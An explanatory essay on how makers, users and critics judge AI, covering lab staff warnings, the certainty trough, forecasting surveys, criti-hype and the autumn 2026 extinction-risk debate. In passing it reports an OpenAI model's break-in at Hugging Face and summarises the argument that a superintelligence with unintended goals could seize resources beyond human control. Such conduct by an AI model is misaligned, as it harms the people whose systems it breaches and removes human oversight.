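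Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The question was still open on 16 September, when the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in a letter asking the Senate for AI safety rules. The letter listed whistleblower protections among further measures that deserved attention.

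Such a law could get a dismissed employee her job back, but it could not restore the value of her shares if her warning lowered it, or help a researcher who loses a grant to a rival with a bolder proposal.

### What staff at AI companies now say

Despite these pressures, staff at the leading AI companies do voice doubts. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some insiders want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

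Two dozen sources cannot show what share of the staff agrees, and worried people are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. Mills also quotes one researcher anonymously, who may have feared punishment or may only have been discussing confidential work. A company could learn more by asking its staff the same questions twice, once anonymously and once by name, and comparing the answers.

Other employees have spoken openly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn that AI could kill everyone, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly agreed with him (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers express fear privately but soften their words in the press "to sound sensible". If he is right, they are under pressure to seem moderate rather than optimistic.

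Marks, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), said that the more senior employees are, the more they worry. He said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The directors in the two-lab game are in a similar position. They can see that they would all be better off with restraint, but they lose out if they try it alone.

The leading AI companies themselves warn about the dangers of AI in general, so they do not seem to enforce optimism about them. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* described a fortnight in which the two companies warned in papers that AI was advancing too fast for regulators, released their most powerful models yet and filed paperwork to go public. An employee who calls AI dangerous is repeating what her employer says. She probably risks more by arguing that a particular model should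 not go on sale next month, because a delay would cost the company revenue. Anthropic told Mills that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a delay in training a recent model. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. If objections from staff regularly led to delays like these, that would be good evidence that staff can voice doubts about a product as well as about the technology.

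There is much less evidence that employees think the models are weak. Mills's sources describe unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Many employees are probably optimistic about what AI can do because they have seen results like these. Doubts about the business are harder to assess. An employee who thought customers would never pay enough to cover the models' cost would have a lot to lose by saying so around the time of a share sale.

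## Who is most certain about a technology, its makers or those at a distance?

The AI company employees who doubt that their models are safe have watched those models at work, unlike most people who buy AI or make laws about it. While studying nuclear missiles, MacKenzie (1998) found that the relationship between familiarity and confidence is complicated. In *The Certainty Trough*, he called it an oversimplification to think that the makers of a technology trust it most and that people who know little about it fear it.

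### Missile guidance and the certainty trough

A long-range Cold War missile steered itself. Onboard instruments sensed every change in its speed and direction, and a computer used their readings to work out where it was. A tiny error in one instrument could make the warhead miss by hundreds of metres. The engineers who built the instruments knew how many assumptions lay behind each accuracy figure. For instance, the United States test-fired its missiles from California across the Pacific, and had to infer from those tests how they would perform flying over the Arctic to the Soviet Union.

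The officials and planners who used the figures seldom had to think about such assumptions and were more confident than the engineers. The greatest doubts came from people who opposed the missiles or distrusted the institutions behind them. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, wanted the country to rely on bombers, and he made the missiles' supposed accuracy a campaign issue. Later critics complained that the test results were secret. An article in The New York Review of Books raised the problem of "bias", the distance between the target and the centre of the area where the missiles land. Ten missiles that land close together look accurate, but they will not destroy an underground silo if they all land a kilometre from it.

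MacKenzie sketched the pattern as a curve of people's uncertainty against their distance from the technical work. Uncertainty starts high among the makers, falls to its lowest point among users who are committed to the technology but do not produce the knowledge about it, and rises again among people who distrust the institution or prefer a rival technology. The name "certainty trough" is a little confusing because the dip is in uncertainty, so the people at the bottom are the most certain.

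The curve is a sketch, not a plot of measurements. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a post on a reading group's blog, also objects that its bottom axis mixes up how close people are to the work with whose side they are on. A bomber pilot may know as much about missiles as the officer who commands them, yet he belongs at the far end of the curve. This makes the trough hard to apply to AI, because someone who has hardly thought about AI is far from the work but is not an opponent, and it is unclear where she belongs.

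Users may be too certain partly because caveats get lost before reaching them. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes research by Virginia Leavell on experts who present an AI system's output to other people. Experts who tempered the output kept their authority, while those who played up the technology risked creating "illusions of certainty".

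Makers are not always the most cautious, though. For *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they dealt with. She found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting faults in their own models. One user in her study, quoted in the blog post *Truth Machines* (2006), complained that the developers had built a shell that outside ideas could not enter. Lahsen also had trouble separating makers from users. They are hard to separate in AI too, since a programmer at Anthropic who writes code with Claude is both.

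### What people remembered about pig organs

Brown and Michael applied the certainty trough to xenotransplantation, which means transplanting animal organs and tissues into people. They interviewed university and company researchers, surgeons, a regulator and the chair of a kidney patients' organisation, among others, and asked what they had once expected.

In the early 1990s, scientists hoped that adding human genes to pigs would prevent hyperacute rejection, in which the patient's immune system destroys a foreign organ almost at once. One British company expected to start clinical trials in 1996. A researcher recalled heart surgeons talking as if everyone would get a pig's heart at fifty. A kidney surgeon said that he and many colleagues "did not realise it was going to be a long haul". A company scientist explained that people had expected pig organs to behave like human ones once hyperacute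 rejection was solved, but other immune barriers remained. A regulator pointed out that the official committee included a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because everyone had been thinking about whole organs, not about using animal cells to treat the brain.

Brown and Michael call this kind of remembering *retrospecting prospects*, or recalling the future one used to expect. *Prospecting retrospects* means using those memories to argue about what will happen next. Their interviewees largely agreed about the past but disagreed about what it implied for stem cells, then the exciting new field.

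The kidney surgeon still had high hopes for stem cells. He thought xenotransplantation had struggled because putting a pig's kidney into a person is "an unnatural thing to do", and he saw no reason to expect such serious obstacles with human cells. The chair of the patients' organisation said patients thought stem cells had overtaken pig organs, partly because growing human cells sounded simpler. But a researcher at the Roslin Institute, where scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, predicted that stem cells would hit the "same brick walls", since people in any new field are under pressure to hype it for money.

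Brown and Michael attribute the disagreement to people's distance from the research. The Roslin researcher worked close to the primary research and applied the lesson to every new field, while people further from stem cell research saw it as a fresh start. Their explanation is plausible but rests on a few quotations. The surgeon had done immunological work on xenotransplantation himself, yet seeing that field disappoint up close did not make him cautious about the next one.

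The more sceptical speaker was not clearly the better judge either. The surgeon had a testable biological reason for his optimism. The Roslin researcher said that gene therapy had "died pretty much a death", but US regulators approved one for inherited blindness in 2017. In 2024, surgeons transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient. Past disappointments are a good reason to ask harder questions, but they can also lead people to give up on a technology too early.

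Scientists who promote their own companies don't fit the trough, because they are makers and yet sound very certain. Brown and Michael therefore amended it so that one person can be both maker and user. A scientist doing research is cautious because she knows which experiments went wrong. When she uses the same results as an entrepreneur to attract investors, she counts as a user and speaks with a user's confidence. She may feel no contradiction between the two roles.

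Something similar appears among people who work on AI. For *Beyond the hype* (2023), De Togni, Erikainen and colleagues interviewed 18 scientists, 4 clinicians and 8 people from companies and care organisations about AI and robots in healthcare. The interviewees distrusted the hype but also used it to win investment. One senior scientist who had spent a career on assistive robots did not fully trust them and advised paying human carers more. The most prominent scientists were slightly more pessimistic than the rest. However, the researchers found interviewees through personal contacts, so like-minded people may be over-represented.

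The amendment makes the trough hard to refute, because a maker who sounds unsure fits the curve as a researcher, and one who sounds sure fits it as an entrepreneur. Comparing the same scientists' private forecasts with their pitches to investors would be a fairer test.

### What surveys about AI show

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) is the best source for comparing groups. The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also recruited about 1,400 members of the US public and 60 "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

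The table gives results from two rounds in spring 2026, which the institute published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The first and last rows are medians.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| By what year is there an even chance that AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more? | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
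| Will AI's overall impact on the US over the next 20 years be positive? (share answering "somewhat" or "very") | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| How likely is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050? | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The public, the group furthest from the work, expected slower progress than the experts did and was less hopeful about AI's overall impact. But it gave much lower odds of a major disaster.

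Someone can predict fast progress without being certain of it, so the table is not a direct measure of certainty. On a yes-or-no question, 50 per cent is the least certain answer. By that measure, the experts at 62 per cent and the public at 35 per cent are about equally unsure, though they lean in opposite directions.

The spread of dates in a forecast is a better guide. In the same spring, the institute asked about AGI. It defined this as a commercially available system that beats nine in ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The typical expert was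 therefore fairly sure that AGI would come, but was uncertain by decades about when.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public when an AI system would have subjective experience, and how confident they were in their forecasts. Median confidence was 51 per cent among the researchers and 52 per cent among the public. This is only weak evidence against a simple link between closeness and certainty, because building AI systems probably gives people little special insight into consciousness. The survey also had no separate group of committed users, whom MacKenzie would expect to be the most confident.

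Question wording can mislead readers as well. The institute asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of events at the end of 2030. It first reported the average answer, 23 per cent, as the chance the average expert gave to "rapid" AI progress by then. But an expert who expects 23 per cent of the panel to call progress rapid whatever happens can answer "23" without thinking that rapid progress has a 23 per cent chance. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* set out the problem, and the institute corrected its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

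Managers who buy AI would be the closest match to MacKenzie's confident officials, but the panel has no separate group for them. *Sociotechnical expectations of vehicle automation in the UK trucking sector* (Hopkins and Schwanen, 2023) did include managers, in 61 interviews that also covered lorry drivers, industry representatives and civil servants. Interviewees generally thought automation would come sooner and more easily on motorways than on other roads, but they found it hard to name dates. They disagreed about whether automated lorry convoys were practical and about what drivers would still do. Their experience at work strongly shaped their answers. This suggests that users see unresolved problems of their own, which may have little to do with how the technology is built. A haulage manager who knows nothing about the software, for example, may know a great deal about how deliveries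 go wrong.

### Confident about capability and afraid about safety

MacKenzie's curve has a single scale for uncertainty, which suited missiles because the makers promised accuracy and the critics doubted it. With AI, someone can doubt that a system will be safe because they are very sure it will be capable. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, for example, was not due to a belief that its models were too weak.

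The forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* had a similar outlook. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. These views are common among people who work on AI safety but not typical of AI researchers in general.

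*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed a broader sample of 2,778 published researchers in 2023. It asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard a slightly different version of the question, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent. The gap does not show that people outside the field are more afraid than researchers, because the audience had chosen to attend and AI had advanced a lot in the two years between the surveys.

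The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it is that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 per cent if it is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. A typical expert who becomes more confident in AI's capability therefore has reason to become less confident in its safety, so a single curve cannot show both kinds of confidence.

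On capability, the heads of AI companies fit Brown and Michael's amendment well, because they raise money and sound much surer than the experts. In January 2025 Dario Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything. That August, Elon Musk agreed with a user who wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The median expert on the panel expected white-collar employment to grow by 2 per cent by 2030. But the institute chose those quotations as examples of aggressive forecasts, so they may exaggerate the gap.

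The certainty trough may fit better on safety. Safety staff resemble the guidance engineers because they know which tests a model failed and which tests nobody has run, while customers mostly see a product that works. But whether customers are more confident is a guess until somebody asks laboratory staff, business customers and opponents of AI the same question about safety.

### Does working in a laboratory make someone a better judge?

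People who work at an AI laboratory can use models months before the public does, and they know what their colleagues plan to build next. This gives them an advantage in predicting what AI will be able to do next year, but it helps much less in predicting how many hospitals will buy it.

The opposing argument is that insiders are surrounded by enthusiasts and stand to gain if they are right. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, an older essay, pointed out that researchers had long predicted the end of various professions and the imminent arrival of self-driving cars. AI has since improved enough that much of the scepticism about its abilities looks dated. Even so, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts know the technology but have no track record of predicting AGI.

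In its 2025 surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute found no pattern of industry experts forecasting faster AI progress than economists. We might expect such a pattern if insiders were unusually optimistic. Of its 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, where chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Even if employees of those companies had quite different views, the responses of the other 56 experts could have hidden the difference.

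The evidence so far is mixed. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30 per cent or less. The Anthropic mathematician proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, with AI in 2026, and this early success supports the company leaders who expected fast progress. But Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI would probably surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, and it did not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters did about equally well on the 38 questions from an older tournament that can now be scored.

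Discussion does not seem to reduce disagreement much. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 specialists and generalist forecasters who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. After long discussions, both groups had barely changed their estimates.

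Evidence might bring experts and superforecasters closer to agreement. METR (2025), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported their estimates of the chance that AI progress would become three times faster. When both groups were asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, their estimates converged, at 20.5 and 18 per cent. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating humans on day-long tasks, because many of them already expected this by 2027.

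## Do counter-narratives deflate a promise or feed it?

A *counter-narrative* is a rival account that disputes the dominant promise about a technology. If a company promises to end hunger with a new crop, for example, someone will probably reply that the crop will ruin small farmers. Counter-narratives sometimes lower people's hopes for a technology, but a critic who warns that AI will soon be able to kill everyone may leave an audience more impressed with AI than before.

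### Bigger promises, bigger objections

Joly suggested in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* (2010) that the wider the claims for an innovation, the stronger the counter-narrative will be. Advocates who need a lot of money and new rules have to persuade many different groups, which gives more people a reason to object.

Joly's main example is genetically modified (GM) crops, which their promoters presented as the answer to world hunger. Opponents replied that hunger has political and economic causes and that peasant farmers could not afford the seeds. Some alleged a conspiracy. He thought that each side became trapped by its own exaggeration. In France, people accused anti-GM activists of keeping treatment from children with cystic fibrosis, because the activists opposed a maize that produced a medical enzyme. GM plants then turned out not to be the only way to make the enzyme.

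Promoters also cause distrust when they tell investors and patent offices that a technology is radically new, but tell worried citizens that it is only a small step beyond what people have always done. Anyone who hears both descriptions has good reason to be suspicious.

Joly suggested a link between big promises and strong opposition, and illustrated it with technologies that are famous partly because people fought over them. A fair test would also include grand promises that met little resistance. High-temperature superconductors, for example, caused great excitement in the late 1980s but no comparable public opposition.

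### Why gloomy stories about AI spread

In 2017 a high-school student told the Swiss researcher Marc Audétat that machines would soon do everything and that his lessons would be useless. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (2022), Audétat traced this fear to a 2013 study by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. They examined 702 occupations and estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk of automation. The estimate was about what machines might become able to do, but it soon appeared in a headline as the claim that 47 per cent of all jobs "will be automated by 2034".

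Audétat's explanation is that too many stories compete for people's limited attention. He thinks that by about 2010, promises of a bright future had become too optimistic to believe, so a frightening future stood out. In his view, a precise number also helped. He contrasts the Oxford study with a 2014 Pew Research Center report, in which many experts expected new jobs to make up for the lost ones. That report attracted almost no coverage, probably because it had no striking figure. He did not measure the coverage of either study, so his interpretation is plausible but untested.

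He also says that the gloom eased after March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian and the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke over the political misuse of Facebook users' data. Bad news about technology could ease the gloom because the fear of losing every job to machines depended on the machines being extremely capable, and Uber's car had failed to stop for a pedestrian.

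An older case shows how a counter-narrative can make a promise better known. In 1923 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane gave a lecture in which he imagined pregnancy outside the body. Aldous Huxley mocked such ideas in *Brave New World* (1932), and Audétat credits the novel with making the lecture famous. But the novel did not generally make its readers want artificial wombs. Attention helps a promise only if it leads some people to support it.

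### What is criti-hype?

A forecast that AI will replace half of all workers may appeal to employers even though it frightens workers. In *You're Doing It Wrong*, Vinsel (2021) coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and repeats them as warnings. His targets were academics and journalists, including Shoshana Zuboff, whose book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* warns that internet companies can use personal data to steer what people do. Advertisers pay those companies for this power, so a critic who assumes it is real is repeating the companies' sales pitch.

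By this definition, a warning is criti-hype only if it relies on an inflated claim about the technology. A researcher who tests targeted advertisements, finds that they work and then warns about them is not producing criti-hype. So we have to know how well a technology works before we can call a warning about it criti-hype.

Vinsel returned to the subject in 2024. According to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained that scholars who denounce the harms of technology often study fashionable inventions that hardly anyone uses yet and neglect technologies that are hurting people now. His complaint about priorities is reasonable, but a technology is usually easier to change before everyone depends on it.

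By 2026 some writers were applying the word to a different group. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, used it for technology companies that exaggerate the dangers of their own products to seem powerful. The critics Vinsel described were outsiders who had believed the publicity. AI researchers who warn about AI have more to gain from exaggerating than those critics did, but they may also have seen evidence that the critics had not.

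### Four positions on AI

Critics of the AI companies' promises disagree with each other about how capable AI will become, and about how much its capability matters.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect AI to become far more capable than people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system behaves as its makers want, but nobody chooses the system's goals, and nobody can reliably read them. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, after which people invented sweeteners that supply almost none. They argue that a superintelligence with similarly skewed goals would take whatever resources it could use, and people could not stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international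 halt because engineers could not learn from a mistake that killed everybody.

Someone who doubts that anyone can build a superintelligence could still accept this argument, because it is about what would happen if somebody did. The argument is weakest on how far a system's goals would differ from the intended ones. The sweetener example shows that a process like training can produce goals nobody intended, but not that those goals would be lethal. It also matters whether weaker systems would go wrong in visible ways first, which would give engineers a chance to learn.

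In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that AI is oversold. They describe chatbots as elaborate autocomplete, which strings words together without understanding them, and they see promises of paradise and warnings of extinction as two versions of the same hype. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced it in a 1955 grant proposal, partly to tie together the varied problems they wanted to work on. People now use it for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess or transcribe speech. Bender thinks that grouping these programs under one name makes it sound as if one machine could do all of it.

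She is right that the label can mislead. A hospital learns nothing about a chatbot from the success of a protein program. But "membrane technology" also began as a label that helped researchers raise money, and it became a real field. The word "autocomplete" is now a poor guide to what language models can do, since some can solve difficult competition math problems. Bender and Hanna could still be right that the models do not understand what they write.

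In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) reject the idea that careful users can avoid AI's harms. They object to the systems and to the companies and governments behind them, so one person's good intentions do not address their objection.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will matter a great deal, but slowly. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. After researchers invent a method, companies must turn it into products and people must change how they work, so Narayanan and Kapoor expected economic transformation to take decades. They also thought people could keep control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. Some readers took "normal" to mean unimpressive. Narayanan and Kapoor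 (2025) corrected them in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, and added that anyone who had come round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood it. Their thesis is mostly about how quickly society can absorb AI, so one weak model does little to support it.

They updated this position in November 2026, when they and a colleague announced a new research organisation, STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take obstacles such as regulation and the habits of organisations. They place many AI chief executives among those who take the power seriously and ignore the obstacles. They also place some of the industry's fiercest critics there, because those critics concentrate on slowing down the technology. Other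 people try to protect existing professions and institutions from any disruption.

STABL aims to take both the power of AI and the obstacles it faces seriously. For instance, its founders ask how to make clinical trials faster, because trials will still take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they plan to measure how close it is to automating AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. The emphasis has changed since 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", but the claim that institutions are slow remains. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a superintelligence need not wait for institutions to approve of it.

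In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, warned against reporting a system as less capable than the evidence shows, the opposite mistake from hype. One of his examples was a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to passages that programs had to answer questions about. The average score of 16 programs fell from 75 per cent to 36 per cent. Other researchers kept citing this as evidence of a weakness in language systems generally, even after newer systems did much better on the test.

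Bowman thought underclaiming would damage researchers' credibility and leave society unprepared for the harm capable systems might do. He later joined Anthropic, so he now has an interest in people believing AI is capable. But readers don't have to trust him on this, because they can look up which system an experiment tested and when.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Anticipating one objection, he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*.

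Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. That is well above the median of 5 per cent in the survey by Grace and colleagues, even though their question set no ten-year limit. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

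The British socialist writer Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and said the industry had used claims about it as a "PR game" for more than a decade. Nathan Robinson, who publishes an American left-wing magazine, asked how exactly AI would kill everyone.

The science writer Philip Ball (2026) was kinder to the two researchers in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. He believed that both were sincere and blamed journalists for failing to question them. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, Coxon pointed to an OpenAI model's recent break-in at Hugging Face, and Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. Ball also complained that nobody seemed curious how Hubinger had reached his number, which seemed to come from "thin air". An estimate for something that has never happened has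 to rest on judgement, so Hubinger can't be faulted for lacking a formula. But an interviewer could still ask him which steps he thinks lead to extinction and how likely he considers each one.

Two days later, Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. Marx likewise argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that such stories impress investors. The news site Zeteo paired Marx's essay with one by Soares, who argued that the threat is real.

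Leigh Phillips answered Seymour and the other sceptics on 18 September in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips agreed that the industry exaggerates, but pointed out that the wolf in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" is real. False alarms are dangerous because people stop responding to true ones. Phillips also cited worried people outside the industry, such as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. But Bailey had warned about risks to the banking system, which is a much weaker claim than Hubinger's. Phillips accepts this, and argues that AI could be far more dangerous than the sceptics admit even if extinction is unlikely.

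The same essay presents the millennium bug as a predicted disaster that never happened. But programmers spent years repairing old software before 1 January 2000, so the lack of a disaster does not prove that the alarm was false. People still argue about how much of that work was necessary, since some countries that did little also had few problems.

In October, Ball made a broader charge in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that the AI industry had imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He argued that technology companies have cultivated a myth of geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand, so the public assumes they know best. This may well help explain why journalists deferred to Coxon. But the companies did not invent the extinction story, although they gave it a much bigger audience. As Ball himself mentions, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of the danger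 in *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, the year before OpenAI existed. Yudkowsky had been warning about it for even longer.

Jones's article appeared the next day and used the same fable as Phillips. Jones mocked Coxon and Hubinger for offering no evidence, but also said that rogue AI could pose serious risks by building biological weapons or attacking infrastructure. Jones and Phillips agree more than their titles suggest, since both think that exaggerated warnings make it harder to respond to real dangers.

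### Can a warning be self-serving and true?

Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning of extinction can also serve as advertising. Such a warning could still be true. Seymour goes further in the "PR game" remark, moving from the claim that a warning helps the company to the claim that it is false.

That inference leaves out a condition of Bayes' rule, which is that a warning counts against a danger only if it is less likely when the danger is real. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause a disaster. If an AI company would issue a warning 60 times in 100 whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. But a company with a dangerous product may keep quiet because it fears lawsuits. If it would warn only 40 times in 100 when the danger was real, and 60 times when it was not,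 the estimate should fall to about 7 per cent. Even then, the listener has little reason to be sure that the danger is imaginary.

The sales-pitch explanation doesn't fit Coxon well. He gave up his job while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he called for measures that could stop it from improving its products. This is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. But sincere people can be wrong, and most of the progress he described was visible to outsiders.

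A single resignation is also weak evidence because AI companies employ so many people. Imagine a company with 5,000 staff, each of whom has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning with a public warning even if there is no danger. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will do so is

1 − 0.999<sup>5000</sup> ≈ 0.993.

So we should expect a resignation like Coxon's whether or not he is right. A reporter would learn more from counting the resignations than from interviewing the most eloquent person who resigned. We should expect about 5 resignations if there is no danger, and about 25 if real danger makes each employee five times as likely to leave.

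Evidence about motive still helps us decide what to check. A company that profits from seeming powerful has little reason to correct people who overestimate its models, so outsiders should test those models themselves. The company may also prefer discussing a distant catastrophe to discussing fraud or copyright. Ball cites Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who points out that talk of extinction may create a smokescreen for present dangers, whether or not anyone intends it.

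In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments did not cover legislators, who have limited time and might neglect one problem while they deal with another.

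It is also unclear how much the warnings help the companies. Jacobin observed that the warnings had not hurt business, but customers might be paying for AI simply because it is useful. Once shares in OpenAI and Anthropic trade publicly, economists could check whether prices rise or fall when employees issue new warnings.

Politicians are using the warnings against the companies. In early September, before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI research until the country had strict safety rules. After the resignation, Sanders argued that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger. The same warning may convince an investor that AI will be immensely valuable and a senator that nobody should be allowed to build it, so it can raise expectations of what AI can do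 while weakening political support for developing it.

### Taking sides

These arguments do not divide neatly into left and right. Seymour and Phillips published their opposing articles in the same socialist magazine two days apart. Many on the left see talk of extinction as a distraction and would rather organise against data centres and poor working conditions. Sanders, also on the left, made extinction part of his case for a ban. The Trump administration has been keen to beat China in AI.

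In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Green (2026) argues that hype is harmful because it concentrates money and power in the AI industry and leaves the public with little say over how the technology develops. He thinks that debating the accuracy of hype doesn't address this problem and that teaching people how AI works won't fix it, so he recommends attacking the legitimacy of those who spread hype and building movements that can pursue alternatives.

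He is right that someone could object to this concentration of power even if every promise about AI came true. But movements also need accurate information. A union negotiating over automation has to know which jobs AI can actually do, or it may use its bargaining power on the wrong ones.

### Does the press simply amplify hype?

Ball and Jones both accused journalists of repeating dramatic claims without questioning them. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) tested the related belief that news coverage of AI is mostly hype. They collected 208 articles about AI from three American newspapers, published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained graduate students recorded whether each article emphasised drawbacks or benefits, whom it cited, and whether it contained "hype rhetoric" (extremely positive or grandiose expectations) or "disappointment rhetoric" (about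 how AI had fallen short of earlier hopes).

Most articles contained neither kind of rhetoric, and disappointment was more common than hype. Nine in ten focused on the present. More than half mentioned AI's shortcomings, but only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Five mentioned massive job losses, which fits Audétat's view that this fear had faded.

The tone varied greatly with the newspaper and the people it cited. In the table, "invested" people are those developing or selling the AI product in question, including university researchers. The remaining articles in each row did not lean either way.

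| Articles (number) | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| All (208) | 37% | 46% |
| *The Washington Post* (48) | 50% | 29% |
| *The New York Times* (60) | 43% | 38% |
| *The Wall Street Journal* (100) | 27% | 58% |
| Citing only invested people (52) | 21% | 71% |
| Citing invested people and others (115) | 32% | 46% |
| Citing no invested people (41) | 71% | 12% |

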